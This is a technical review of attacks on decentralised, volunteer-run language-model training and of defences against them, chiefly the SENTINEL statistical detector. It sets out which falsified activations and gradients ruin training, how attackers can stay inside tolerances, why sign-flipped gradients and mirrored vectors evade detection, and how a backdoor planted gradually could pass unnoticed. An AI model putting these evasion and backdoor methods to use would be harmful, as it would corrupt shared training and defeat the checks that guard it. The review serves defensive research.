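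Catching an attacker late can still be useful if the organisers can go back to a checkpoint from before the attack began. But one failed check doesn't show when the cheating started, so they would have to recheck the peer's earlier work or go back further than necessary.

### Why honest machines disagree

All of these schemes compare two results, and GPUs run by two honest peers rarely produce exactly the same numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each value and rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations affects the answer. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, each addition rounds back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among many parallel units, and different GPU models and software versions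 split them differently.

Lu and colleagues describe their check as a test for equality and mention no tolerance, although they used four types of GPU: A40, V100, RTX 3090 and Quadro RTX 5000. An exact test on that mixture would probably have raised false alarms constantly, so either their code allowed for small differences or the recovery experiments didn't depend on real comparisons. The problem would grow over time if each machine updated its own copy of the weights, since small differences in the gradients would build up in the copies.

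One solution is to make every machine round the same way, as the verification system Verde does with operators that give bit-identical results. The other is for the checker to accept an output if it differs from the recomputed one by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The organisers could measure how much honest machines' outputs differ and set $\varepsilon$ just above that. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, they will ban honest volunteers with unusual hardware.

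An attacker can make any change that stays within the tolerance. In the three-stage example, a tolerance of 1% lets stage 2 send 5.94 instead of 6. Stage 3 then outputs 2.97, so the error is −1.03 instead of −1, and stage 1's gradient is 3% too large. The percentage triples because the error is the small difference between two larger numbers, the output and the target.

Dolatabadi and colleagues give a worst-case bound for this growth. If a fraction $\gamma_s$ of the replicas at stage $s$ are malicious and each can shift its activations by up to $\varepsilon$ unnoticed, the stage's averaged parameter gradient shifts by at most

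$$\gamma_s \, G_s \, \varepsilon .$$

The factor $G_s$ is the product of how strongly stage $s$'s output depends on its own weights and the most that each later stage can magnify a change in its input. The bound was derived for SENTINEL's statistical threshold, but this part of it also applies to a recomputation tolerance. If each of five later stages can double a change, a deviation may grow 32-fold by the end of the pipeline. The tolerance should therefore be tightest at the early stages.

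An attacker can also choose the direction of its deviations. Honest rounding errors are more or less random and largely cancel out, so their sum over $N$ microbatches grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, while the sum of deviations that always point the same way grows as $N$. After 10,000 microbatches, the attacker's total would be about 100 times the accumulated rounding error, even if each deviation were the same size as an honest rounding error. A lazy peer could instead use the tolerance to save work by computing at lower precision than agreed.

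In Agora, the tolerance would have to be wider still, because two honest replicas hold slightly different weights and would give different outputs even on identical hardware. The wider tolerance might most help someone planting a backdoor, since weights altered to react to a trigger word may barely change the output on ordinary text, which is all the checker sees during training.

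## SENTINEL's attack tests: how much damage each corruption does

Tolerances and random checks both let some false values through, so it matters how much harm a given false value does. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured this by repeatedly training the same small model with malicious peers, varying the attack and running each one with and without their detector. The runs without the detector appear to be the most systematic published evidence of how much damage a malicious stage peer can do.

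### The test runs

The model uses the Llama 3 design from Meta and has 574 million parameters in 16 layers. Each layer is a stage with eight replicas, which makes 128 peers. Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated these peers on a few data-centre machines and fixed the routes between them, so the third replica of stage 4, for example, always passed its work to the third replica of stage 5. In each step, eight microbatches therefore followed eight separate routes.

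The first layer and the last two stayed honest. In every other stage, two of the eight replicas were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers, six peers, started at the same time. Those six are under 5% of the machines, but if they sit at random places in the grid, more than half of the microbatches pass through at least one of them, since a microbatch avoids all six with probability $(7/8)^6$, or 45%.

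Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the attacks began after the first 1,000. Each step used 96 passages of 1,024 tokens, so a run processed about half a billion tokens. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists 62.4 billion tokens, more than 120 times as many, for the company's Pluralis-13B run of September 2026.

The clean model was still learning at 5,000 steps. Its loss on held-out text from C4, a large collection of web pages, was 3.82, and a clean run of 30,000 steps reached 3.35. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran no undefended attack for longer than 5,000 steps, so it is unknown whether mild damage fades or builds up over a longer run.

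### Seven ways to falsify a vector

The paper defines seven ways to falsify what a stage sends, in either direction:

- The constant attack sends the same number in every position, such as all zeros or all ones.
- The random value attack sends fresh random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- The scaling attack multiplies the true numbers by a fixed factor. The tests used −1, which reverses every sign.
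- The random sign attack flips the signs of a random 1%, 10% or 30% of the numbers.
- Bias addition adds random noise to the true numbers.
- The delay attack sends what the peer computed 100 steps earlier.
- The invisible noise attack discards the true numbers and sends noise with the same average and a similar spread, so that simple statistics look normal.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also built an eighth attack, aimed at their own detector. The malicious peer keeps a running average of its past output and sends an out-of-date copy of that average, shifted towards a fixed target and with a little noise added.

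The table gives the final validation loss on C4 with no defence. The clean run ended at 3.82.

| What the malicious peers send | False activations | False activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Every sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.98 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 4.62 | 3.99 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 4.57 | 3.93 |
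| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| True values plus noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Invisible noise, three strengths | 7.68 | 4.17 to 4.22 |
| Drifting copy of the running average | 7.78 | 7.78 |

### Ruined or merely slowed

The attacks fall into two groups, those that left the loss at 4.67 or below and those that drove it to 7.67 or above. Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated the first seven kinds of attack on two other collections of web text, FineWeb and OpenWebText, and every attack stayed in its original group.

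The clean run ended at a loss of 3.82, a perplexity of about 46. Runs with ones, random values, stale values or invisible noise in the activations all ended between 7.67 and 7.78, a perplexity of roughly 2,200 to 2,400, which suggests a common cause. These losses would fit a model that has learned how common each token is in English but ignores the surrounding text. Runs with all-zero activations ended at 11.76 on all three datasets. That is a perplexity of about 128,000, roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, so the model was doing no better than guessing tokens at random. The layers of a Llama model have no constant terms, so they turn all-zero inputs into all-zero outputs, and no information about the text reaches the end of the pipeline.

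In the milder group, flipping 1% of the signs in the activations did slightly more damage than flipping 30%, and reversing every sign did much less than either. This order held on all three datasets, though the gaps between the partial flips are small and each figure comes from a single run. Full reversal may be milder because it keeps all the information in the vector, only mirrored, while random flips scramble it differently each time.

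If the numbers in a vector are of similar size, flipping 1% of the signs changes the vector by about 20% of its length. A recomputation check with a tolerance near rounding error would easily catch this. A check that flags only large changes might miss it, even though the flips raised the model's perplexity from 46 to 107.

Lu and colleagues also used sign reversal as their forward attack, and at their 70% attack rate it usually multiplied perplexity many times over. In the SENTINEL test it raised perplexity only from 46 to 61. Lu and colleagues' pipeline had one machine per stage, so an attacked step contained no honest work to dilute the false signal. In the SENTINEL runs, the lanes without an active attacker kept supplying honest gradients. Lu and colleagues were also fine-tuning finished models, while the SENTINEL model was learning from scratch, so the figures are not directly comparable.

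Validation loss measures only whether the model still predicts ordinary text. It would miss a backdoor like the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted.

### Why the same trick can be mild on gradients

All-zero activations ruined the model, while all-zero activation gradients raised its loss by only 0.12. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute such differences to activations being larger in magnitude and to false activation gradients not spreading as far.

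The zero-gradient result fits the reach argument well. When a peer returns zeros, the earlier stages in its lane learn nothing from that microbatch but still learn from the other lanes. A peer that wants credit without doing the backward pass could therefore send zeros and do little visible harm, whereas sending ones or repeating old gradients would ruin the run.

Magnitude explains less of the damage from false gradients. Four of the gradient attacks raised the loss to between 9.6 and 10.8, higher than any activation attack except all zeros. Contrary to the expected pattern, added noise barely affected training when applied to activations (a loss of 3.89) but destroyed it when applied to gradients (10.81).

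The damage seems to depend more on the size of the false value relative to the true one than on its absolute size. Suppose the honest activation gradients in eight lanes are all 0.001. If one peer reverses the sign of its gradient, the average across the lanes falls to 0.00075, which still points the right way. If the peer sends 1 instead, the average becomes 0.126, and less than 1% of it comes from honest peers. The backward pass multiplies the gradient it receives, so this imbalance carries through to the parameter gradients of the earlier stages. A vector of ones does less to activations because their true values are much larger. Small activation gradients therefore protect the model against attacks that scale with the true value, but make it more vulnerable to attacks of a fixed size. The results for added noise would fit this explanation if the noise was equally strong in the forward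 and backward passes, but the paper does not give the strength it used.

Delayed gradients don't fit either explanation. A gradient from 100 steps earlier should be about the same size as a current one, yet delayed gradients drove the loss to 10.16. With invisible noise, which is also close to normal in size, the loss ended at about 4.2. Both are wrong for the text being processed, and the paper doesn't explain why delayed gradients did so much more damage.

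The effect of reach is also hard to judge from these runs, because the attackers were at random stages and the paper reports one combined loss. Running the same gradient attack at each position separately would test the effect directly. The highly damaging gradient attacks suggest that wide reach isn't necessary for severe damage. Every later stage depends on the output of the early ones, so damaging a few early stages may be enough.

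### How quickly the damage comes, and whether it lasts

Dolatabadi and colleagues plot training loss step by step, with vertical lines marking when groups of six attackers start. They cite these curves as evidence that some attacks damage training within a few steps, but they don't report how many steps each attack takes.

The training settings make rapid damage plausible. The runs clipped gradients, but they also used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When gradients keep pointing the same way, AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however small clipping has made the gradients. At the peak learning rate of 0.0006, ten steps in a consistently wrong direction would shift a weight by about 0.006, and weights in models of this kind usually start at around 0.02 or less.

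None of the undefended runs continued training after the attackers were removed, so they cannot show whether an honest swarm could repair the model or how long that would take.

The final validation losses only partly show how much lasting damage each attack did to the weights. Measuring validation loss needs no backward pass, so false gradients can't affect the measurement, and the loss of 10.63 after all-ones gradients must come from damaged weights. For false activations, the paper does not say whether the malicious peers also falsified their output during validation. If they did, the loss of 7.68 after stale activations would fall as soon as the organisers removed those peers, and the lasting damage would be smaller than the table suggests.

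### The run on 128 separate machines

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attacks in a real SWARM system, where messages crossed a network and routes varied. They rented 128 cloud machines from Amazon, one for each peer, and used 32 trainer nodes to route the microbatches. The model was the same size, with 16 stages of eight replicas each, and the peers compressed their traffic 25-fold using Pluralis's subspace method. Three of the eight replicas in each untrusted stage were malicious, instead of two.

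In the first of two scenarios, the attackers falsified only activation gradients, and each started independently at a random time. In the second, they also falsified activations, and 15% of them started together. Without a defence, training broke down. The paper shows this in a loss curve but doesn't give the final loss.

The run lasted 2,500 steps, and every attacker followed a fixed script written by the researchers, whereas a real saboteur could adjust an attack after seeing how the swarm responded. The run is still the better evidence that these attacks work outside a simulated grid, with different kinds of GPU and many trainers choosing routes at once. But each malicious peer drew its attack at random from a mixture, so the run can't show which attacks did the damage or whether the ranking in the table would hold in a real swarm.

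## SENTINEL's detector: checking activations against a running average

Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated all those attack runs with their detector, SENTINEL, switched on. It keeps an average of each stage's recent outputs and flags a peer whose output lies at an unusual distance from that average, without recomputing anything.

### The algorithm, step by step

The organisers place a verifier node, a machine they trust, between each stage and the next, so that all traffic passes through it. In a swarm, the trainer nodes can serve as verifiers.

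For each stage, the verifier stores an exponential moving average of the activations, in which older values gradually lose weight. With $d$ replicas, and $h_t^{(r)}$ for the activations that replica $r$ sends at step $t$, the average is

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_t^{(r)} .$$

In most of the tests, $\beta$ is 0.9, so the newest step makes up a tenth of the average and a value loses half its weight in six or seven steps. The verifier keeps a second average for activation gradients, with $\beta = 0.8$. It excludes flagged values from both averages.

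Honest activations differ from text to text, so SENTINEL relies only on honest peers staying at a fairly steady distance from the average. The verifier compares each new vector with the average from the step before, using four measures:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding numbers.
- The normalised Euclidean distance shifts and rescales both vectors to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages the squared gaps. It ignores overall size and responds to the pattern.
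- The sign flip ratio is the share of positions where the two vectors have opposite signs.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both vectors onto random directions and measures how far the values of one would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

For each measure the verifier also keeps the distances of the vectors it accepted over the last 100 steps. It sorts them and finds the quartiles: a quarter of the distances lie below $q_1$, half below $q_2$ and three quarters below $q_3$. It then flags a new distance $\Gamma$ if

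$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1) .$$

The multiplier $k$ starts at 1.5 for activations and 3 for activation gradients. The verifier then adjusts it until only a target share of the stored distances would fall outside the range. In the main experiments, the target for activations was 0.01%. Eight replicas produce 800 distances in 100 steps, so the range effectively has to cover all of them, and an attacker's output can deviate about as much as the most extreme recent honest output and stay within it. An abnormal result on any one measure triggers a flag.

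Each flag adds one to the peer's violation counter. The verifier permanently bans a peer at its fifth violation, or immediately if a deviation is 100 times beyond the threshold. After 100 clean steps in a row, it removes one violation. If it flags more than half of a stage's replicas in the same step, it treats this as a change in the data and discards that step's flags.

The verifier also warns the verifiers at later stages about the affected microbatch. They label anything abnormal in it "tainted by upstream", don't count it against any peer, and leave it out of their averages. The false activations still travel to the end of the pipeline, so the attacker notices nothing. On the way back, the verifiers replace the activation gradients in that lane with the stored average. If the peer falsified an activation gradient instead, the stages before it receive the stored average.

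The replacement contains no information about that lane's text, but training continues on the other seven lanes, so a few replaced signals don't noticeably affect the loss.

### One check with numbers

Suppose a stage outputs only four numbers and the stored average is (2, −1, 4, 0.5). Over the last 100 steps, the mean absolute differences had quartiles of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With $k = 1.5$, the verifier accepts any mean absolute difference within 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.3 of the median, so between 0.4 and 1.0.

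An honest peer sends (2.6, −1.8, 3.4, 1.3). The gaps are 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, so the mean gap is 0.7 and the vector passes. The table shows the results of the same test on five false versions.

| What the peer sends | Mean absolute difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The true vector | 0.70 | Accepted |
| Every sign reversed | 4.15 | Flagged |
| All zeros | 1.88 | Flagged |
| A copy of the stored average | 0 | Flagged as too close |
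| The true vector, 5% larger | 0.73 | Accepted |
| (1.4, −0.2, 4.6, −0.3) | 0.70 | Accepted |

The last row is the true vector reflected through the average. Every number in it is wrong by 1.2 or 1.6, yet it is exactly as far from the average as the true vector is. The other measures make this harder to exploit. Here the reflected vector differs in sign from the average in one position out of four, while the true vector differs in none, so the sign flip ratio might catch it.

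If the accepted vectors at this step average (2.1, −1.2, 4.2, 0.6), the stored average moves a tenth of the way there, to (2.01, −1.02, 4.02, 0.51).

### Results against one attack at a time

Dolatabadi and colleagues score the detector with F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of accused peers who were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious peers whom the detector caught. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is low if either one is low. These are the results on C4, where the clean run ended at a loss of 3.82:

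| What the malicious peers send | F1, false activations | Final loss | F1, false activation gradients | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 100% | 3.83 |
| All ones | 100% | 3.82 | 94.1% | 3.82 |
| Random values | 100% | 3.83 | 100% | 3.82 |
| Every sign reversed | 100% | 3.82 | 0% | 3.89 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 100% | 3.83 | 0% | 3.99 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 100% | 3.82 | 0% | 3.98 |
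| 30% of signs flipped | 94.1% | 3.84 | 0% | 3.94 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 3.84 | 100% | 3.83 |
| True values plus noise | 88.0% | 3.83 | 100% | 3.83 |
| Invisible noise, three strengths | 100% | 3.82 to 3.84 | 85.7% to 88.4% | 3.94 to 3.97 |
| Drifting copy of the running average | 100% | 3.84 | 100% | 3.82 |

Without a defence, many of these attacks pushed the loss above 7.6. With SENTINEL, the final loss under every activation attack was within 0.03 of the clean run's. SENTINEL banned most attackers after six or seven steps, close to the minimum of five. Three of the gradient attacks (ones, random values and added noise) were so far out of range that it banned the attackers after one step. The detector also caught all the attackers who sent the drifting copy, even though they knew how it works.

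If 24 peers attacked during a run, an F1 of 94.1% means that the detector caught all 24 and also accused three honest peers. On FineWeb it did worse against the 10% sign flips in activations, where a precision of 51.1% works out to 24 attackers and 23 honest peers accused, nearly a third of the 78 honest peers in the untrusted stages. The loss still ended at 3.83, but accusing that many honest peers would lose a volunteer run goodwill, which the loss curve would not show.

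### Mixed attacks, larger models and a real swarm

In a harder test, three of the eight replicas in each untrusted stage were malicious. They all began attacking at the same time, each with a randomly chosen attack. F1 was 87.8% on C4, 86.7% on FineWeb and 89.5% on OpenWebText, and the losses stayed within about 0.01 of the clean runs. The C4 scores are consistent with the detector catching 36 of 39 attackers and accusing seven honest peers.

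Using this mixture, Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran the detector with one measure at a time. Mean absolute difference alone reached an F1 of 79.0% and a loss of 3.88. Normalised Euclidean distance alone had a similar F1, 75.0%, but a final loss of 10.27. A high F1 doesn't mean that training is safe, because F1 counts every attacker equally, and missing a few particularly harmful ones can ruin a run.

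Performance was patchier away from the main set-up:

- On a grid of 256 peers, the detector caught only about a quarter of those adding noise to activations. That run ended at 3.98, compared with about 3.90 where the detector caught every attacker.
- On a model of 1.2 billion parameters, it never caught the peers adding noise, in either direction. The loss was 3.74 for activations and 3.81 for gradients, against 3.72 for the clean run.
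- On the same model, it caught every peer sending stale activations, but with a precision of 37.5%. Since 37.5% of the peers in those stages were malicious, accusing everyone there would have scored the same.
- On a model of about four billion parameters with 176 peers, F1 was 79.6%. Precision was 94.9% and recall 68.6%, and the loss was 3.71 against 3.67.

The SENTINEL paper reports little tuning for the two larger set-ups in the first three items. That is a fair explanation, but it also means an organiser would need to tune the detector for each new model, using attacks the organiser can anticipate.

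Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of several parallel sub-networks, which might make activations less predictable. With settings copied from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the detector reached an F1 of 81.8% on a small Llama 4-type model and 95.9% on a small DeepSeek-V3-type model. Both models ended within 0.03 of their clean runs.

Runs of 30,000 steps gave F1 scores between 80.9% and 88.6%. Half the peers in each untrusted stage were malicious, but only one attacked in each round, so these runs mainly test whether the thresholds stay stable over time. The median ban came after five steps, but the average was as high as 320, so a few attackers lasted a very long time.

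The 128-machine swarm needed some changes because no single verifier sees a whole stage there. Each of the 32 trainer nodes kept its own averages from the microbatches it routed, and the trainers pooled them once, at the end of the warm-up. They shared violation counts through the swarm's distributed hash table, and any trainer that saw a peer exceed the limit banned it for all of them. Replacing suspect gradients with zeros kept training more stable than replacing them with the stored average. SENTINEL flagged no honest peers. It caught 75% of attackers when they falsified only gradients (F1 85.7%) and 66.7% when they falsified both kinds of signal (F1 80.0%). Training did not diverge, and Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the misses to attacks too weak to matter.

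SENTINEL also describes a danger specific to swarms. If one attacker escapes detection, random routing spreads its output to every trainer, so all the running averages drift, and the trainers may then flag all of a stage's honest replicas as malicious. In the fixed grid, the damage is limited to one lane at worst.

### Are the missed attacks harmless?

The paper's central claim is that attacks the detector misses have a negligible effect on training. Sign-flipped gradients test this best, because the detector caught none of those attackers on C4 or FineWeb. On C4, those runs ended between 3.89 and 3.99, and turning on the detector made no real difference.

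The loss gaps of 0.07 to 0.17 between the attacked models and the clean one are roughly nine times the ordinary variation between runs, or more. When Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two of the defended experiments with five random seeds, the final losses had spreads of 0.004 and 0.008. In perplexity, the clean model scores about 46 and the attacked ones between 49 and 54.

The gap can also be measured by the amount of training it represents. The clean model reached 3.82 after 5,000 steps and 3.35 after 30,000. If the loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, a clean run would have passed 3.89 at about 3,800 steps and 3.99 at about 2,600. Real curves are usually steeper early on, so these counts are probably too low. Even so, the attackers may have wasted a quarter or more of the honest computing, which is negligible compared with a ruined run but expensive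 for whoever is paying for the machines.

The ranking of attacks doesn't fully fit the claim either. Without a defense, sending all-zero gradients did slightly less damage than flipping 1% of gradient signs (3.94 against 3.98), yet the detector caught every peer sending zeros and none of those flipping signs.

A likely reason is that gradients from different texts mostly cancel, which leaves their average close to zero. If one number in the average is 0.01 and the true gradient is 0.50, the true gradient is 0.49 from the average and the reversed gradient, −0.50, is 0.51 from it, so the verifier can barely tell them apart. Activations have larger averages relative to their spread, so the verifier can detect a flip. Tighter thresholds would probably not help. In the 1% gradient test on OpenWebText, the detector flagged four of the 24 attackers and 29 honest peers, as calculated from the scores.

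### What the convergence theorem proves

The theorem behind the claim assumes that fewer than half of the replicas in every stage are malicious, that the threshold $\tau$ is fixed, and that the optimizer is momentum SGD, which steps along a running average of recent gradients. In words, training then settles near a point where the loss is flat, and the distance from that point is proportional to $\tau$. In symbols, after $T$ steps,

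$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{L_0 - L^*}{\alpha T} + \frac{C_2\,\zeta^2 + D\sigma^2}{\alpha}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\gamma_s\, G_s\, \tau}{L_\Omega (1+\gamma_s)} .$$

The left side is the average squared size of the gradient, which is zero at a flat point. The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on. The $\sigma^2$ term is the usual noise from sampling text, and $\alpha$, $C_2$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the optimizer's settings. $\zeta$ measures the attackers' influence, as the furthest they can push a stage's averaged parameter gradient without raising a flag. $\zeta$ depends on the malicious share $\gamma_s$, on the amplification $G_s$ through later stages, and on $L_\Omega$, the most the detector's distance can change per unit of change in its input.

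The proof of the formula for $\zeta$ has a gap. It shows that a falsification of size $\varepsilon$ changes the measured distance by at most $L_\Omega(1+\gamma_s)\varepsilon$, so a sufficiently small falsification never triggers a flag. The theorem requires the reverse, that every larger falsification does trigger one, which does not follow. The mirrored vector in the worked example is a counterexample for one measure, because it is far from the true vector but its distance from the average is the same. Reversed gradients look like a practical case of this. The theorem could be repaired by assuming that the distance always grows by some minimum amount as the falsification grows, but the measures in SENTINEL don't have that property.

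The theorem also covers a simpler system than the one tested, which used a moving threshold and the AdamW optimizer. Even if the theorem held exactly, a bound proportional to $\tau$ can still be large, because $G_s$ can be large. Dolatabadi and colleagues write that their bounds are not tight and that they wanted to connect detection with training dynamics. The experiments are much better evidence for SENTINEL than the theorem.

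### The assumptions, and the replies to objections

SENTINEL needs its verifiers, the trainer nodes, to be uncorrupted. In their appendix, Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that the organisers run these nodes anyway and that they are cheap. For a model with four billion parameters, they estimate that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, against $1.21 for a stage peer. If volunteers ran the trainers, the system would need authentication, which the paper leaves to future work. In SWARM, the participants host the hash table where the trainers store violation counts, so the organisers would also have to stop a malicious peer from resetting its own count or raising someone else's.

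The averages and thresholds come from a warm-up of 1,000 steps in which every peer is honest. When the researchers switched detection on earlier, it flagged the attackers but also many honest peers. They respond that large runs commonly start under the organisers' control. In their example, a 40-stage model begins on 40 trusted machines and then opens to 280 volunteers. The trusted machines stay so that the organisers still have one complete pipeline if volunteers leave. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of the appeal of volunteer training, because in that example the organisers must own an eighth of the machines and run the warm-up with an eighth of the eventual computing power.

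The organisers also run the first stage and the last two, where a peer could tamper with the text or the loss directly. That is three of the 16 stages in a 16-stage model, and three of the eight in the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

Every stage must have an honest majority, both to keep the average close to honest behaviour and because the verifier treats flags on more than half the replicas as a sign that the data has changed. SENTINEL answers the objection that 25% or 37.5% malicious peers is unrealistic by noting that earlier research on Byzantine peers assumed between 19% and 47%, and that detection improves with fewer attackers. It relies on random assignment of peers to stages to provide the majority, but wrongly banning honest peers can remove it. In a stage with five honest replicas and three attackers, three wrong bans leave the attackers in the majority, and if they act together,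 the verifier will attribute their flags to a change in the data.

In these tests, collusion means the share of attackers who act at the same time. The detector worked up to about 60% collusion, but above that it wrongly flagged many more honest peers. With three attackers among eight replicas, 60% is about two acting at once. The test used only one attack, invisible noise in the activations, so it provides little evidence about attackers who agree on what to send, for example by all shifting their output slightly in the same direction to move the average.

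Two peers on the same stage could also swap the activations of the texts they are processing. Both vectors would be genuine and current, so their distances from the average should look normal, but later stages would be predicting the wrong text. The closest attack tested is the delay attack, which the detector caught even when the gradients were only slightly delayed. It is unclear why the detector catches nearly current gradients so well, so swapping should be tested separately.

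### Cost compared with duplicated work

The main argument for SENTINEL is speed. Dolatabadi and colleagues compare it with the duplication scheme of Lu and colleagues, listing 12,966 tokens per second for SENTINEL and exactly half that, 6,483, for duplication. They describe the comparison as conceptual, so the lower figure appears to be derived from the assumption that half the machines only repeat the other half's work. The 100% detection rate they list for duplication is also an assumption.

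Keeping a running average surely takes far less computation than a second forward and backward pass. Banning peers also reduces the swarm's computing power, though according to the SENTINEL paper, a swarm with many peers per stage can spare some.

### Hidden behaviour with normal statistics

All of this concerns attackers who want to interrupt training. SENTINEL inspects only a peer's output and never tests whether the peer used the right weights. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they do not address.

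The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted would probably be difficult for SENTINEL to detect. The training text never triggered it, and the attacker introduced it gradually by training a backdoored version of its stage in advance, then adding a tenth of the difference between the backdoored and original weights every 25 steps. With $\beta = 0.9$, a running average keeps only about 7% of its old content after 25 steps, so it would mostly have caught up with each addition before the next.

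Nobody appears to have tested SENTINEL against this attack. With several replicas per stage, SENTINEL would compare the attacker's output with an average made mostly from honest peers' outputs, which might expose a large change. A small change could pass as normal variation between texts.

### Recomputing only the suspicious work

No other statistical detector for traffic between stages appears to have been published. Related work from 2026 returns to recomputation, but in a different setting, where a customer pays one company to fine-tune a model and wants proof that it did the job.

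In the protocol from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the company divides the computation into blocks and records the state at each boundary with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The customer picks some blocks and reruns them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The customer then checks the hashes and compares the numbers within a tolerance. Rerunning a block requires only its own boundary states, so several machines can check different blocks at once.

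*ReplayAudit* (2026), which also deals with outsourced fine-tuning, traces the idea of choosing what to recompute to Proof-of-Learning. That 2021 method prioritizes unusually large weight updates.

Something similar could work between stages. A trainer node already holds the input and output of every stage, so it could have a trusted replica redo any microbatch that SENTINEL flags, and count a violation only if the results differ. This would clear most of the honest peers that the detector now flags, and it would take little extra computation because flags are rare. It would not catch sign-flipped gradients, which raise no flag. Random rechecks could catch those, because a reversed gradient is far outside any sensible tolerance and the damage seems gradual enough for late detection to be useful.

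## Random routing and random stage assignment in a swarm

SENTINEL works only if honest peers are in the majority at every stage. To achieve this, Dolatabadi and colleagues rely on organisers assigning peers to stages at random, which should spread an attacker's machines across the model. Swarms also vary the route of each microbatch, so peers have no fixed neighbours. Random assignment and random routing protect against different things, because assignment determines which stage a peer holds and routing determines which peer handles a microbatch.

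### Routes and reach

Random routing does not keep microbatches away from malicious peers. Suppose a model has 16 stages and a quarter of the replicas at each stage are malicious. The chance that a microbatch meets only honest peers is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%. If the trainer node also drew a new peer at each stage for the backward pass, there would be 32 draws and the chance would fall to about 0.01%. Agora avoids this extra exposure by sending the backward pass to the peers that handled the forward pass.

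Random routing neither helps nor hurts a single attacker. If the attacker runs one of a stage's eight equally fast replicas, it handles an eighth of the stage's microbatches whether routes are fixed or random.

When routes are fixed, the damage several attackers can do depends on their positions. In a grid with eight lanes, eight attackers at eight different stages can corrupt every microbatch if each sits in a different lane, but only an eighth of the traffic if they all sit in the same lane. With random routes, the same eight attackers handle about 66% of microbatches in either case. Random routing therefore reduces the damage from an attacker who can choose positions, but increases it if the attackers would otherwise have landed in the same lanes.

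Replicas differ in speed, and trainer nodes give faster peers more work. According to Snewin's figures, an RTX 3090 can do about 4.4 times as many operations per second as a T4, an older data-centre card. One 3090 with seven T4s would get about 39% of the stage's traffic, and two 3090s with six T4s would get about 59%. An honest majority of peers may therefore handle only a minority of the microbatches. In the swarm version of SENTINEL, each trainer node updates its running average with every output it accepts, so faster peers also have more influence on the average.

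A peer can increase this share by cheating. Trainer nodes estimate a peer's speed from how quickly it replies, and a peer that makes up its results can reply sooner than one that computes them.

Snewin reports that SWARM's original routing put new peers at the front of the queue for work so that trainer nodes could measure their speed quickly. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving then took work from fast ones, so Pluralis moved new peers to the back. Pluralis did this to improve throughput, but the change also stops an attacker from getting to the front of the queue by rejoining under a new name.

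### What random routes add

Random routes make it harder for colluding peers to cover for each other. Under Lu and colleagues' duplication scheme, if routes are fixed, a malicious peer at stage 4 whose checker at stage 5 is an accomplice can cheat undetected for the whole run. In a swarm, the trainer node picks the stage 5 peer after stage 4 has replied, so the attacker must decide whether to cheat without knowing who will check its output. If two of the eight peers at stage 5 are accomplices, the chance that four false outputs in a row all reach an accomplice is 0.4%. Random routing helps in this way only if neighbours check each other, which they don't in SWARM or Agora.

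Random routes can also help identify a malicious peer. Suppose one peer at stage 5 corrupts every microbatch it handles, badly enough for the loss to jump. On fixed routes, all the bad microbatches come from the same lane, so its 16 peers are equally suspect. On random routes, the first bad microbatch also leaves 16 suspects, but each innocent one has a one in eight chance of being on each later bad route. After four bad microbatches, the expected number of innocent suspects left is $15 \times (1/8)^3$, about 0.03.

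Trainer nodes choose the routes and receive the losses, so they could compare peers by the losses on the microbatches each peer handled. SENTINEL does not do this. The comparison would take longer with many attackers. If a quarter of the peers at all 16 stages were malicious and always active, only about one in 75 of an honest peer's microbatches would be clean, and none of a malicious peer's would be. A few hundred microbatches per peer would be enough to tell them apart if every corruption affected the loss. Attackers who cheat only occasionally would make the difference smaller. The comparison would miss false activation gradients, because they do not change the loss on their own microbatch.

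### What random routes cost

When routes are random, one attacker's output eventually reaches every honest peer at the next stage. If that stage has eight replicas, this takes about 22 of the attacker's microbatches on average. According to Avraham and colleagues, Agora's trainer nodes send passages one at a time, and each optimizer step covers 2,048 of them. An attacker with an eighth of a stage's traffic would handle 256 passages per step, so every replica of the next stage would almost certainly have false signals in its gradient before the first update.

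Robust aggregation therefore can't filter out the damage afterwards, although it could if routes were fixed and attackers were in fewer than half of the lanes. SENTINEL's running averages are vulnerable in the same way.

### Capturing a stage

Honest majorities, robust aggregation and votes between replicas all depend on counting peers. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities to gain more influence over these counts. An open project is exposed to this because one person can run many peers on one or more machines.

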